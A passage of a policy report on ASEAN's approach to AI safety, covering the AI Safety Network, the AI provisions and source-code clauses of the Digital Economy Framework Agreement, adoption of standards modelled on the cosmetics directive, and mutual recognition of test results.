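| 14 November 2026 | Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) | Economic ministers | Binding after entry into force, due in May 2027 | Officials plan the first projects |

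### The guides and the roadmap

The first guide was light-touch even in draft. Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* (2023) described a confidential draft as business-friendly and as a setback for the EU, which wanted other regions to adopt rules like its own. ASEAN digital ministers adopted the final version in February 2024.

The guide is for organisations that develop or use AI, and "security and safety" is one of its seven principles. Its most usable part covers human oversight. An organisation first estimates how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. It then decides whether a person should approve every decision, supervise the system and step in when necessary, or leave it to run alone. Software can recommend shoes without supervision, but it should not diagnose cancer that way. A health ministry could send this method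 to its hospitals as an instruction without waiting for a new law.

The 2024 guide covered what it called traditional AI, such as software that scores loan applications, but not the chatbots that most people now think of as AI. In January 2025, ministers added an expanded guide on generative AI. It recommends work on incident reporting, independent testing, and research into safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). These recommendations were easy to adopt because they aren't binding, which also means a developer in California can ignore them.

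At the same meeting, ministers approved the Responsible AI Roadmap, which runs from 2025 to 2030 and is aimed at governments. In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2025), called the 2024 guide a "baseline standard" and said the two newer texts gave members practical tools.

None of this changed anyone's legal position, but it probably saved small governments some work, as Brunei's quickly drafted national guide suggests. We do not know whether any AI system became safer. ASEAN does not seem to have published a count of the organisations that follow either guide, or compared their systems with those of other organisations.

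### The AI Safety Network

The network was Malaysia's idea. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025), a statement from the government agency that handled the preparations, says that digital ministers endorsed the project in January 2025. Malaysian officials then did a feasibility study and consulted the other members. Leaders adopted the declaration in Kuala Lumpur that October. They say in its opening lines (ASEAN, 2025) that they want to unlock AI's potential while reducing its risks.

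Most of the network's functions help officials learn from one another. CADE, a project that supports civil society groups, lists the functions in its summary *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*: sharing knowledge, coordinating research, encouraging cooperation between disciplines and helping governments develop safeguards. The list does not include testing models before release or collecting incident reports. Research and knowledge-sharing are broad enough terms that members could add both later if somebody proposed it.

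Participation in the network is voluntary and non-binding, as Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* also records. The network will support two existing groups: the senior officials who prepare the digital ministers' meetings, and a working group on AI governance. ASEAN normally decides by consensus, so the network's staff will probably need every government's agreement before starting anything sensitive. For example, staff might test a chatbot used by one member's tax office and find that it gives away personal data. Without a rule agreed in advance, that member could object to publishing the finding, and the other ten might never hear about the fault.

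Leaders asked ministers to work out a sustainable funding model and left Malaysia to draft the proposal. Under ASEAN's charter, all members contribute equally to its main secretariat in Jakarta. Using the same formula for the network would be fair in one sense, but it would limit the budget to what Laos and Timor-Leste were willing to pay. Malaysia could instead cover the core staff and ask outside partners to fund particular projects. Japan is one candidate, since a joint text published by its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications mentions an ASEAN–Japan initiative on AI.

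The network has been slow to open. In December 2025 the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* gave 2026 as the likely launch year. In January digital ministers meeting in Hanoi endorsed the leaders' declaration, and Malaysia's digital minister announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*. Six months later, Kao (2026) said in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* that the network "will be formally established within this year".

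By early December 2026 there was no clear public sign that this had happened. No budget, staff list, guidance or test result from the network seems to be available. Fourteen months is not especially long for an intergovernmental body, but AI can change a great deal in that time. A state that needs help with an incident this winter would do better to call Singapore directly.

In the same speech, Kao said there was a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". This is stronger than anything in APEC's texts and is at least related to loss of human control. But governments can't act on this consensus until someone measures what models can do, and the network's listed functions don't include measurement.

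ASEAN members signed a treaty on disaster management in 2005, and in 2011 they set up the AHA Centre in Jakarta, which monitors floods, storms and earthquakes and alerts national agencies. The centre is a fairly good model for a shared AI incident desk because it gives small countries warnings they could not produce alone. One important difference is that a government may prefer to keep quiet about an AI failure in its own benefits system, whereas it gains little by hiding an earthquake that its neighbours' instruments will detect anyway. Another is that the disaster centre was backed by a treaty, while the AI network has only a declaration.

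Digital ministers usually meet at the start of the year. They are still responsible for the network's operating rules, so their next meeting is a good opportunity for a small member to make a specific proposal. It could propose that every government name a contact point and that the secretariat keep the list, so that the network has a practical use from the day it starts.

### What DEFA requires on AI

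Officials under the economic ministers negotiated DEFA separately from the safety network. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes DEFA as ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. Talks began in September 2023, and ministers signed the agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026.

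The public saw little of the negotiations. Foundation for Media Alternatives' *ASEAN civil society urges transparency and public engagement* describes a joint letter of 23 October 2025 in which digital rights groups, trade unions and consumer advocates complained that they had no access to the drafts. Ministers announced the next day that they had substantially concluded the talks. Three days after receiving the letter, ASEAN's governments named civil society as a partner in the AI Safety Network. The following June, after the talks had ended, techUK told British technology companies in *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* that the text was still not public.

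A binding treaty can contain articles that require very little, usually because of the verbs they use. "Shall" creates a duty, "shall endeavour to" creates a duty to try, which a government can meet with modest effort, and "recognise" only records an opinion. In the AI article of the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, the parties "recognise" the importance of governance frameworks and "shall endeavour to promote" their adoption, so a party could hold one seminar a year and argue that it had complied.

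DEFA's AI provisions are probably about as soft. The negotiating framework that ASEAN ministers endorsed in 2023 placed AI under "Cooperation on Emerging Topics", which aimed to set up ways for regulators to cooperate. Before the signing, Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2026), wrote that the provisions on emerging technologies establish cooperation and the sharing of good practice but "lack binding obligations". The reports from Manila don't contradict this. Cepeda and Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, both list AI among the subjects covered, but neither reports any specific duty to test a model, report an incident or limit a use. VERA Files' *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market* (2026) summarises the agreement's main areas and presents AI as a tool for members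 to use for innovation.

A firmer article would not have been hard to write. For example, "Each party shall name a contact point for serious AI incidents within six months" is binding, cheap and easy to check. Once officials have the text, they can test each sentence of the AI article by asking what a government would have to do, and by when, to comply.

DEFA's rules on data may prove more useful for AI safety than its article on AI. A hospital in Cambodia that wanted a Singaporean laboratory to check its diagnostic software would need to send scans abroad. Data protection rules have already obstructed this kind of work for a research group in Kenya, and clearer rules on transfers could remove that obstacle. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told Cepeda that countries ready to move data in particular sectors could work together, subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality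 and national security.

### Disputes and entry into force

If one ASEAN member thinks another has broken an economic agreement, the dispute goes to a standing procedure under ASEAN's charter, unless the agreement provides its own. The two governments first consult. If that fails, a panel hears the case, and either side can appeal. No member is publicly known to have taken a case to a panel. In 2008, the Philippines took its complaint about Thailand's treatment of imported cigarettes to the World Trade Organization instead.

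The dispute procedure is of limited use for AI safety. Only governments can use it, so it offers no remedy to a patient harmed by a faulty AI system. A complaining government would also have to persuade a panel that another member had breached a specific duty, which would be hard if the AI article only requires members to cooperate.

DEFA is due to enter into force on 13 May 2027, 180 days after the signing. Several reports give the date as "early 2027", but the day count is a better basis for officials' planning. The 2019 agreement on electronic commerce that DEFA replaces took almost three years to enter into force, so a fixed period is an improvement if members keep to it.

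The date may not mean the same thing for every member. Before the signing, *How ASEAN is testing the concept of digital multilateralism*, an article republished by Viet Nam's chamber of commerce (VCCI), said that members would still have to ratify and implement the agreement. Some will also need to change their own laws. Timor-Leste's representatives took part in the ceremony, but Walker's (2026) *ASEAN signs agreement to integrate digital trade and payments in Southeast Asia* reports, citing Singapore's trade ministry, that the country must still complete the procedures needed to accede formally.

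### The testbeds that the ITU expected

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, expected much more of DEFA. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), it said DEFA would be the first trade pact to require "shared AI testbeds, and common safeguards for 'high-impact' models" in all ten countries then in ASEAN. A testbed is a controlled setting, with computers, data and staff, where people can try out a system before the public uses it.

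A shared testbed and common safeguards would both have been very valuable to states without an AI regulator. Laos could have used a testbed it could never afford alone, and the safeguards would have given a company one set of rules for a market of 680 million people.

Nothing in the public accounts of the signed agreement suggests that it contains either. The ITU's statement was already difficult to reconcile with the 2023 negotiating framework, which included cooperation on AI but did not mention testbeds or categories of model. The ITU cited an article on the World Economic Forum's website for the claim, and may have mistaken an enthusiastic forecast for a draft obligation. Researchers were making more ambitious proposals at the time, and such proposals can easily become predictions as people repeat them. ERIA's *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, from an economic research institute in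 Jakarta that serves ASEAN and its East Asian partners, proposed including AI-related commitments in DEFA.

Members could still build a shared testbed as a joint project. Gan said the first projects could be digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents, so AI testing is not an early priority. Singapore is the obvious country to propose the testbed, since it chairs ASEAN in 2027. According to *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026), Singapore's digital minister plans to align members' approaches to AI governance and invest in shared language models and governance toolkits. Her main priority, however, is to get more small businesses to use AI.

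### Source code and the right to inspect

DEFA also protects source code, the instructions programmers write for computers. Abu Hassan (2026) reported in *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November* that Singapore's trade ministry presented this as one area where the agreement breaks new ground. Trade negotiators introduced such clauses because companies feared that governments would demand their code as a condition of entering a market and then pass it to local competitors.

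The same clause can get in the way of a safety inspection. Suppose a health ministry wants to examine the code of a foreign program that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first, to check that the program is safe. If the ministry makes access to the code a condition of sale, it does what a typical clause forbids. The company, or more likely its government, could then object that the ministry has broken the treaty.

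Negotiators usually deal with this through exceptions. In *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA*, written for ERIA, Mahusin and Prilliadi (2025) compared the clauses in recent agreements and advised ASEAN's negotiators on what to include. They distinguish access, in which officials read the code under controlled conditions, from disclosure, in which it reaches other people. Officials can inspect the code without giving away the company's secrets if they read it in a secure room or have it placed with a trusted third party.

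An authority may want to see the code before a product goes on sale, or only when investigating something that has gone wrong. Trade agreements more often provide for access during investigations, but access before sale is more useful for preventing harm.

| Agreement | Access for investigations | Access before sale | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific partnership (CPTPP) | Not expressly guaranteed | Not expressly guaranteed | Not mentioned |
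| UK–Singapore digital agreement | Allowed, with safeguards | Not described | Protected if expressed in the source code |
| EU–Singapore digital trade agreement | Allowed | Allowed, including for conformity assessments | Not mentioned |
| Digital Economy Partnership Agreement | No binding source-code clause | No binding source-code clause | No binding source-code clause |

The CPTPP allows a government to require changes to source code so that software complies with its laws, but does not expressly guarantee that officials can read the code. An authority can therefore order a fix without an express right to inspect the code for the fault. The general ban in most agreements applies to mass-market software and excludes critical infrastructure and software made specially for a government. Many agreements also let buyers and sellers agree on access by contract, which helps a ministry buying its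 own system.

Mahusin and Prilliadi recommended that DEFA allow access to source code before sale and during investigations, and that negotiators assess whether to exempt public procurement. Reports of the signing confirm that the agreement protects source code but do not specify which of these exceptions it includes. Walker mentions national exceptions related to privacy, business confidentiality and national security. None of these obviously covers a hospital program that ranks patients in the wrong order.

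Even a generous exception in DEFA would leave other source-code protections in place. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* points out that DEFA will exist alongside the CPTPP, which has its own. Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Viet Nam belong to both, and must extend the CPTPP's protections to companies from its other members whatever DEFA allows. The United States and China are in neither agreement, so their developers may have no direct claim under these clauses unless a subsidiary in a member country owns the software. A state that has signed a separate trade deal with Washington or Beijing should also check that deal.

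Source-code clauses are also a smaller obstacle to testing frontier models than to inspecting ordinary software. A model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, billions of numbers set during training, so a person could read all of the surrounding code without learning whether the model will help to write malware. Testers can learn more by giving the model thousands of requests and recording its answers, which does not require the source code. The clauses matter more when an authority wants to check the systems around a model, for example whether the stop button works or the company's monitoring software records failures.

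### Keeping every member in

ASEAN's charter makes consultation and consensus the basic rule for decisions. It also allows some members to go ahead with economic commitments and the rest to follow later, if there is a consensus to do so. DEFA's signatories have agreed in advance to this flexible participation, often called "ASEAN minus X". Countries that are ready can start a project and let the others join later so that, as Gan explained, ASEAN does not have to move at the pace of its slowest member.

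The case for the opt-in method is strongest for small and poor members. A treaty that required every state to run a testing laboratory by 2028 would have left out Timor-Leste, Laos and perhaps half of the others, with no say in how the rules developed. Under the opt-in method, they keep their seats, can watch a project before paying for it, and can join later without negotiating a new treaty. Baharudin quotes Singapore's digital minister as saying that ASEAN's strength had always been "working together, despite being different". Members can also improve the text later. In the last weeks of the talks, an official quoted by Antara (2026) admitted that the text was "not yet perfect" but wanted to finalise it and review it periodically.

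The argument against this approach is that a member can attend every meeting, praise every text and do nothing. The need for consensus had already kept the guides voluntary and probably kept the AI article soft. The opt-in rule also lets a government stay out of the projects, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is unprepared or unwilling. Analysts interviewed for China Daily's *ASEAN urged to gear up for a digital pact* (2026) said the real measure of DEFA's success would be whether members could respond to the risks of technologies such as AI. The signatures in Manila do very little to show that they can.

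ASEAN members have accepted firmer obligations in other areas, such as cosmetics and the testing of electrical goods, so consensus does not always produce weak texts. Their free trade area shows how to give poorer members more time while still setting everyone a deadline in advance. The six older members had to remove almost all tariffs on one another's goods by 2010. Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Viet Nam had until 2015, and until 2018 for some products.

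AI commitments could work the same way. Every member could name a contact point within six months. Members with testing staff could start sharing results in the first year, and the others could have until 2030 to join a common project, with training in the meantime. A government that missed its date would at least have to explain itself, whereas DEFA's opt-in rule, as Gan described it, sets no such date.

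Opting in also works much better when a country that stays out mostly hurts itself than when it hurts its neighbours. A country that joins a shared test of chatbots in Malay or Khmer gets the results, so it has a reason to take part. But in 2002 ASEAN members signed a treaty on smoke from forest fires, and Indonesia, the source of much of the smoke, stayed out when it took effect in 2003. Indonesia's parliament did not approve the treaty until 2014.

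AI-assisted scams are the closest equivalent. Criminal groups run large scam centres in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, and many of their victims live in other countries. A project to share reports of these scams would be useful even if only the victims' governments joined. But it could do little to close the centres unless the governments of those three countries took part, and under an opt-in rule they can decline.

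## Adopting a common standard instead of writing national rules

ASEAN governments accepted much firmer obligations on cosmetics than they have on AI, and they drafted little of the technical text themselves. In 2003 the ten members agreed to take their lists of banned and permitted ingredients from the European Union. This is called adoption by reference, where a government names a technical text that somebody else maintains and applies it at home. It is probably the cheapest way for a ministry with no engineers to get a detailed rule, but the rule will have the same gaps as the text.

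### From a forum's decision to a legal duty

Suppose ten members of a forum want hospitals to manage their AI systems properly. They first agree on a standard, an edition and the uses it will cover. This decision seldom binds a hospital, so each member then has to cite the standard in a document that does. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025), a report for the United Nations University, points out that this document can be a law. A health ministry may also be able to add the standard to the conditions of a hospital's licence, and a procurement office can put it in a tender. The hospital or its supplier then has to show that it complies, often with a certificate.

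The harder choice is whether the law should follow later changes to the standard. If the law cites the standard "as amended from time to time", every revision applies automatically. This saves work, but it lets an outside body change national law, which some constitutions do not allow, and a revision could weaken the standard. If the law cites a fixed edition, the rules change only by national decision, but the country may enforce an outdated text for years.

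The main treaty on safety at sea offers a useful compromise, since technical amendments to it generally take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object. If a forum adopted a similar rule for an AI standard, its members would stay up to date even if their ministries were too busy to reply.

### How ASEAN borrowed Europe's cosmetics rules

Some ASEAN members, including Malaysia, used to require government approval before a company could sell a cosmetic. The *Agreement on the ASEAN Harmonized Cosmetic Regulatory Scheme* (ASEAN, 2003) replaced approval with notification. A company notifies the authority in each country where it plans to sell. It also keeps a file on the product's composition, manufacture, safety assessment and known side effects, which the authority can ask to see. The authority mainly checks products after they go on sale.

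The University of Sydney's *Cosmetics regulation under national and ASEAN law* (2015) reports that the lists ASEAN borrowed from the EU banned more than 1,300 substances, compared with 11 under US federal rules. Large manufacturers supported the lists because they already had to meet EU rules to sell in Europe. *ASEAN cosmetics regulation*, a case study for New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), argues that starting with the strictest standard was easier than writing a weaker regional one and raising it later. This is plausible, but one case cannot prove it.

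ASEAN members took ten years to adopt the cosmetics directive, even though its ingredient lists already existed. They signed it in September 2003 and were supposed to apply it fully by January 2008. Singapore met the deadline, while Indonesia finished last, in 2013. New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) found that countries with existing cosmetics rules had more trouble than those with none, because they had to reconcile their old definitions and procedures with the new ones. A state without an AI law may likewise find it easier to adopt a common standard.

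The agreement requires members to adopt the EU lists "including the latest amendments", but in practice regulators from each country review the changes in a committee that decides by consensus. The committee and its scientific body meet twice a year, according to *ASEAN Cosmetic Directive*, a guide from Singapore's Health Sciences Authority.

A circular from the Philippine Food and Drug Administration shows how slow this can be. The scientific body had reviewed 295 EU entries on banned substances over five meetings, and took up the last 23 in May 2023. Nineteen of these were still in products sold in the region, so members agreed to ban them but gave companies until May 2025 to withdraw the products. Some of the EU amendments dated from 2019, so a substance could stay on sale in Southeast Asia for about six years after the EU acted.

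Reviewing each change has some benefits. ASEAN members added a note to one restriction because people in the region might have misunderstood how it applied to moisturisers and skin-lightening creams that also claim to protect against the sun. They also removed a preservative from the banned list, which ASEAN had copied from the EU, after the EU discovered that it had listed the substance by mistake.

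Countries can adopt the committee's decisions quickly. *Malaysia NPRA Updates Cosmetic Ingredient Lists Following ASEAN Cosmetic Directive Updates*, by the compliance consultancy Cisema, reports that Malaysia put decisions from November 2025 into its guidelines by circular in February 2026. ASEAN (2026) issued its latest list of banned substances in June.

The directive also lets a member provisionally ban a product that meets every requirement if it has good grounds to consider the product hazardous, but it must immediately tell the other members and explain why. An AI agreement could easily include the same clause. Some national differences have remained, however. For example, Indonesia banned some hair dyes that the other members allowed (Magnan, 2018, *Cosmed on cosmetic regulation in ASEAN and how it aligns with Europe*).

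### What happened in the weaker member states

Both the Sydney and New Zealand accounts call the directive a surprising success, mainly because ten very different countries adopted it and trade became easier. Neither compares injuries from cosmetics before and after it was adopted.

*Needs Analysis for Narrowing Development Gaps in the Cosmetic Sector* (Kwek, 2013) has the most detailed evidence on the poorer members. Kwek ran a workshop for regulators from Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Viet Nam, and the regulators supplied the numbers themselves.

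| Country | Staff | Notifications a year | Laboratory | Penalty for failing to recall a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | 6, including 3 inspectors shared with medicines | Up to 2,000 | Equipment, but no reference materials | None |
| Laos | 2 | Up to 500 | Could test for 3 of 8 prohibited substances | None |
| Myanmar | 3 | Up to 1,600 | No equipment | None |
| Viet Nam | 6 | 15,000 | Could test only whether preservatives worked | A fine |

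Viet Nam carried out 30 inspections a year, or one for every 500 notifications. All four countries still demanded extra paperwork, such as a letter of authorisation from the country of origin, which took up staff time that could have gone to checking products. Together they had received only four reports of serious reactions, all involving bleaching or whitening products. Three had no mechanism for reporting such reactions, so the low number is a poor measure of how many people were hurt.

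Weak enforcement extended beyond the poorest members. According to the University of Sydney account, audits in Malaysia found significant non-compliance in the files companies must keep. Mercury, which the directive prohibits, is still found in skin-whitening creams. EcoWaste Coalition (2023), a Philippine environmental group, counted at least 25 cosmetics that four ASEAN states had banned over about seven months for containing mercury. The Star's *Interpol ramps up policing amid rising fake cosmetics and medications* (2025) described an illegal trade, conducted mainly online, worth nearly $2 million in Indonesia alone.

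These finds also suggest that authorities were checking products. The Philippine regulator learned of the 25 products through ASEAN's alert system, which passes on what other members' authorities have found. A country with no laboratory can therefore warn its shoppers about a cream that a neighbour has tested. Kwek recommended more sharing of this kind, including a joint online notification system that would flag high-risk products for specialists. The four countries would split the cost.

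An AI forum could copy most of this arrangement. A company selling diagnostic software would notify the health ministry, keep a file of test results and known failures, and accept checks after launch. Such checks would do little about a model that can help someone design a weapon. AI also has no equivalent of the ingredient lists. A laboratory can measure the mercury in a cream and compare it with a limit, but most AI standards do not set limits.

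### Why trade rules favour international standards

A government that writes its own requirements for a product may face a complaint that it is protecting local companies. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, offers a defence. A rule is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it serves a recognised purpose, such as protecting health or safety, and follows a relevant international standard. Another government can still challenge the rule, but it has to overcome that presumption. A government that follows such a standard also generally does not have to notify other members of its draft and wait for comments, which would spare a small ministry some work.

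Small exporters can use the same agreement against large markets. In 2002 Peru won a case against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a European species. An international food standard allowed companies to sell the Peruvian species as sardines too, if the label made the difference clear.

A government may depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose, for instance because of the country's climate or geography. A ministry could argue that tests in English do little to protect patients who speak Khmer, but no WTO panel seems to have ruled on a similar argument.

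The defence has limits for AI. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade covers goods, so it applies to a hospital scanner with AI built in. A chatbot supplied over the internet more probably falls under the WTO's separate agreement on services, where international standards carry less weight. The technical barriers agreement also doesn't name the bodies whose standards count, whereas WTO rules on food safety do. Standards from ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards organisations, have a strong claim to count because national bodies from all over the world can join. A text written by the EU, Singapore or the G7 has a much weaker claim.

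The presumption also would not stop a powerful government from threatening tariffs. The WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so even a clear legal victory may be hard to enforce.

Government purchasing is the easiest place to start. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade does not apply to what governments buy for their own use, and most developing countries have not joined the WTO's separate agreement on procurement. A health ministry can therefore usually ask its suppliers to meet an AI standard, unless another trade deal covers its purchases.

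### What a forum could adopt for AI now

Three existing texts are realistic candidates: ISO/IEC 42001, Singapore's AI Verify, and the reporting framework of the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began under Japan's presidency in 2023.

| | What it checks | Who pays | Who confirms the result | Severe risks from frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's procedures for managing AI | The organisation buys the text and pays a certifier | An outside certifier | Only if the organisation decides to include them |
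| AI Verify | A system's performance on certain tests, and the procedures around it | The software is free; the organisation supplies staff and computing power | Usually the organisation itself | Very little |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | What a developer says it does about the risks of advanced AI | Filing is free; the developer supplies staff time | Nobody, though anyone can read the report | Yes, but with no limits or required results |

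ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, make named people responsible, assess how its systems could affect people, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Both hospitals and developers can follow it. It helps prevent malfunctions, since many failures happen because nobody was responsible for noticing problems. But each organisation chooses how much risk to accept, so a developer could follow all the procedures, release a model that helps criminals write malware, and keep its certificate.

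Some frontier developers already hold the certificate, including Anthropic since January 2025. A small state could therefore easily require it, for the same reason that large cosmetics companies did not mind the EU lists, but the requirement would change little at these developers. The benefit would be greater at local banks, hospitals and software suppliers that have no procedures at all.

AI Verify is closer to a product test. Singapore launched it in 2022 and made the software freely available in 2023. The original toolkit tests whether a conventional system, such as one that scores loan applications, treats groups fairly, copes with unexpected inputs and gives results its operators can explain. It also includes a checklist of procedures. A companion tool, Moonshot, runs sets of questions and simulated attacks on language models. A forum could use Moonshot to test public chatbots in local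 languages once somebody had written the questions.

Singapore has also mapped AI Verify to other frameworks, including the US risk management framework and ISO/IEC 42001. A mapping is a table showing which parts of one text correspond to which parts of another, so that a company can reuse its evidence. It would let members of a forum start with different texts without making a supplier do everything twice. However, it shows only that the texts have similar requirements, which falls well short of functional equivalence. A free toolkit also cannot easily reveal whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon. Testing for that takes specialists and, often, access that only the developer can give, so it is work for AI safety institutes.

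The Hiroshima Process deals most directly with severe risks. Under its code of conduct, developers of advanced AI should test for dangers such as help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Since February 2025, the OECD has run the reporting framework, a public questionnaire about how a developer follows the code. About 20 organisations filed reports in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none of the big Chinese developers did.

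The OECD does not check whether developers' answers are true, and a developer can describe its testing at length without publishing any results. A ministry that buys from the developer can make the report more useful by incorporating the answers into its contract, so that a false answer is a breach of contract. The ministry would still have trouble discovering that an answer was false.

*Diverging paths to AI governance*, a World Economic Forum article by Callegari and Alaamer, presents the Hiroshima Process as a flexible path for countries that are still developing their AI institutions. More than 50 countries and regions have joined its Friends Group. The article also reports that participants in a 2025 dialogue in Kuala Lumpur discussed how the process supports ASEAN's roadmap on AI. Joining the group is easy, but it does not oblige developers to report anything to the new member.

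None of the three does for frontier models what the EU's ingredient lists did for cosmetics. The closest equivalent is probably the safety and security chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign it agree to evaluate their most capable models for severe risks, decide in advance which risks they will not accept, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A forum could ask developers to confirm that they apply the same measures to the models they sell to its members. The forum would rely on European officials to check this, but they have no duty to share what they find.

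### Who wrote the standard?

One objection is that states usually have little part in writing the standards they adopt. Callegari and Alaamer warn that many developing countries risk "being shaped by external standards rather than defining their own". Chin and colleagues similarly find too little input from the Global South in discussions of how different countries' AI rules should work together.

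The figures mostly support the objection. ASEAN members had no vote on the EU's ingredient lists. Singapore wrote AI Verify, and the G7 countries and the EU wrote the Hiroshima code. ISO and the IEC are more open. In 2024 about 40 countries were voting members of their joint committee on AI and roughly 25 more were observers, but most of ISO's more than 170 members were neither.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains that each national delegation on the committee has an equal vote. A draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, so 11 of 40 voting delegations could stop one. But most of the wording is settled before the vote by experts in working groups, who often work for large companies or well-funded institutes. Small states could share the cost of one expert who follows the drafts and briefs all their delegations.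 This would take each state a few days a year, although their national standards bodies would first have to join the committee.

Defenders of borrowed rules usually argue that a borrowed rule is better than none, and the cosmetics case largely supports them. A two-person office in Laos could never have assessed 1,300 substances, and the country's citizens are better off with a badly enforced list than with none. ASEAN members also gained some influence after adoption, because their committee could adjust entries to local conditions.

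A borrowed AI rule could be worse than none if officials misunderstand it or if it shuts out local suppliers. If a minister believes that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means somebody has tested the model, a hospital may remove the doctor who used to check its results. Certification can also easily cost tens of thousands of dollars, including consultants and staff time, which is trivial for Microsoft but perhaps not for a six-person company in Kigali. A forum could avoid much of this by requiring certificates only for high-stakes systems and accepting an AI Verify report from small suppliers for everything else.

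ISO and the IEC charge for most of their standards, which is awkward when a government has made one compulsory, but a forum could negotiate access for its members. Slow revision is a bigger problem. Committees typically revise standards every five years, so ISO/IEC 42001 might not change until late 2028. By then a test of what models can do would be badly out of date, though advice to make somebody responsible for a system will still be sound.

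The need for speed makes it harder to give small states a say. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* compares groups that could write standards for frontier models. It rates the broad membership of the ISO and IEC committee high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise. It considers the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, ten countries and the EU, better suited to setting safety thresholds but rates them low on legitimacy. The trade-off is real, although these ratings come from researchers who want safety institutes to play a larger part.

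No African, Latin American or Caribbean country is among those ten. If such a group writes the thresholds, states in those regions will probably have to adopt them much as ASEAN adopted the ingredient lists. They could reasonably ask for something in return, such as observer seats and a procedure for reporting failures they find in their own languages. The group would have some reason to agree, because its members cannot easily find those failures themselves.

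## Recognising tests and certificates issued elsewhere

If ten states adopt the same AI standard, a supplier may still have to prove ten times that it complies. A company that expects to sell only a few licences in Tonga will probably not go through the process there. Under a recognition arrangement, members accept one another's test reports or certificates, so one test can serve all of them. This could also help a state with no laboratory, but under many existing arrangements every member is expected to provide an institution of its own.

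### The APEC telecoms arrangement, step by step

In 1998 APEC's telecoms ministers endorsed the *Mutual Recognition Arrangement for Conformity Assessment of Telecommunications Equipment*, which covers phones, routers, satellite terminals and similar equipment. It sets out the procedure in enough detail to copy. Suppose a company in Malaysia wants to sell a wireless router in the United States.

Each government first lists the technical regulations, such as limits on radio interference, for which it will accept foreign test results. The router still has to meet American rules, because members do not accept one another's standards as equivalent (a separate 2010 arrangement covers that). The Malaysian laboratory therefore has to know how to test to American requirements.

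Malaysia's designating authority then names the laboratory, which may belong to the manufacturer. The authority can leave the technical checks to an accreditation body, but it remains responsible for the choice of laboratory. Once the American authorities recognise the laboratory, the company can have its router tested in Malaysia.

The next step depends on which phase the two economies have joined. In Phase I, the United States accepts the laboratory's test report but still decides whether to approve the router. In Phase II, a Malaysian certifier can issue the approval too. Phase I requires much less trust, because the importing economy sees the measurements and can disagree about what they mean.

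A member that doubts a foreign laboratory must explain why in writing and allow at least 60 days for a reply. The governments can then inspect the laboratory together. If they find a fault, the laboratory gets another 60 days to correct it or dispute the finding, and the member must give 60 days' notice before it withdraws recognition. The full procedure takes six months plus the time for the inspection. After withdrawing recognition, the member normally still accepts the laboratory's earlier results.

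Six months would be too long to leave a dangerous router on sale, so a separate rule lets any member ban or recall a product immediately, as long as it tells the others why within 15 days. An AI arrangement would need both procedures, because a government may have to switch off a chatbot long before anyone knows whether the testing laboratory was at fault.

The telecoms arrangement creates no legal duties by itself, although two members can make it binding between them by exchanging letters. Members put it into practice in pairs, so its membership figures overstate how widely it is used. The US telecoms regulator, the FCC (1998), announced that 16 of APEC's 18 members at the time had agreed to take part, and APEC now lists all 21 as partners. But NIST's *APEC Tel MRA* (2017), a page from the US standards agency last updated in 2023, lists eight economies with which the United States applies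 it, including Malaysia and Viet Nam but not Indonesia, Peru or Papua New Guinea. APEC's *Fostering International Trade Ten Years of MRA Success* says that developed economies were the most active.

Under this design, a state without an AI regulator would have no laboratory to designate and an empty list of technical regulations. The empty list is easier to fix, because the telecoms text lets members list publicly available contractual arrangements as requirements, and an AI version could do the same. A health ministry could then list the safety conditions from its standard tender.

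### ASEAN's agreement on electrical goods

The ten countries then in ASEAN signed a similar agreement on electrical and electronic equipment in April 2002. It covers goods such as irons and televisions. Governments designate laboratories and certifiers, a joint committee lists them, and members accept their test reports, certificates or both.

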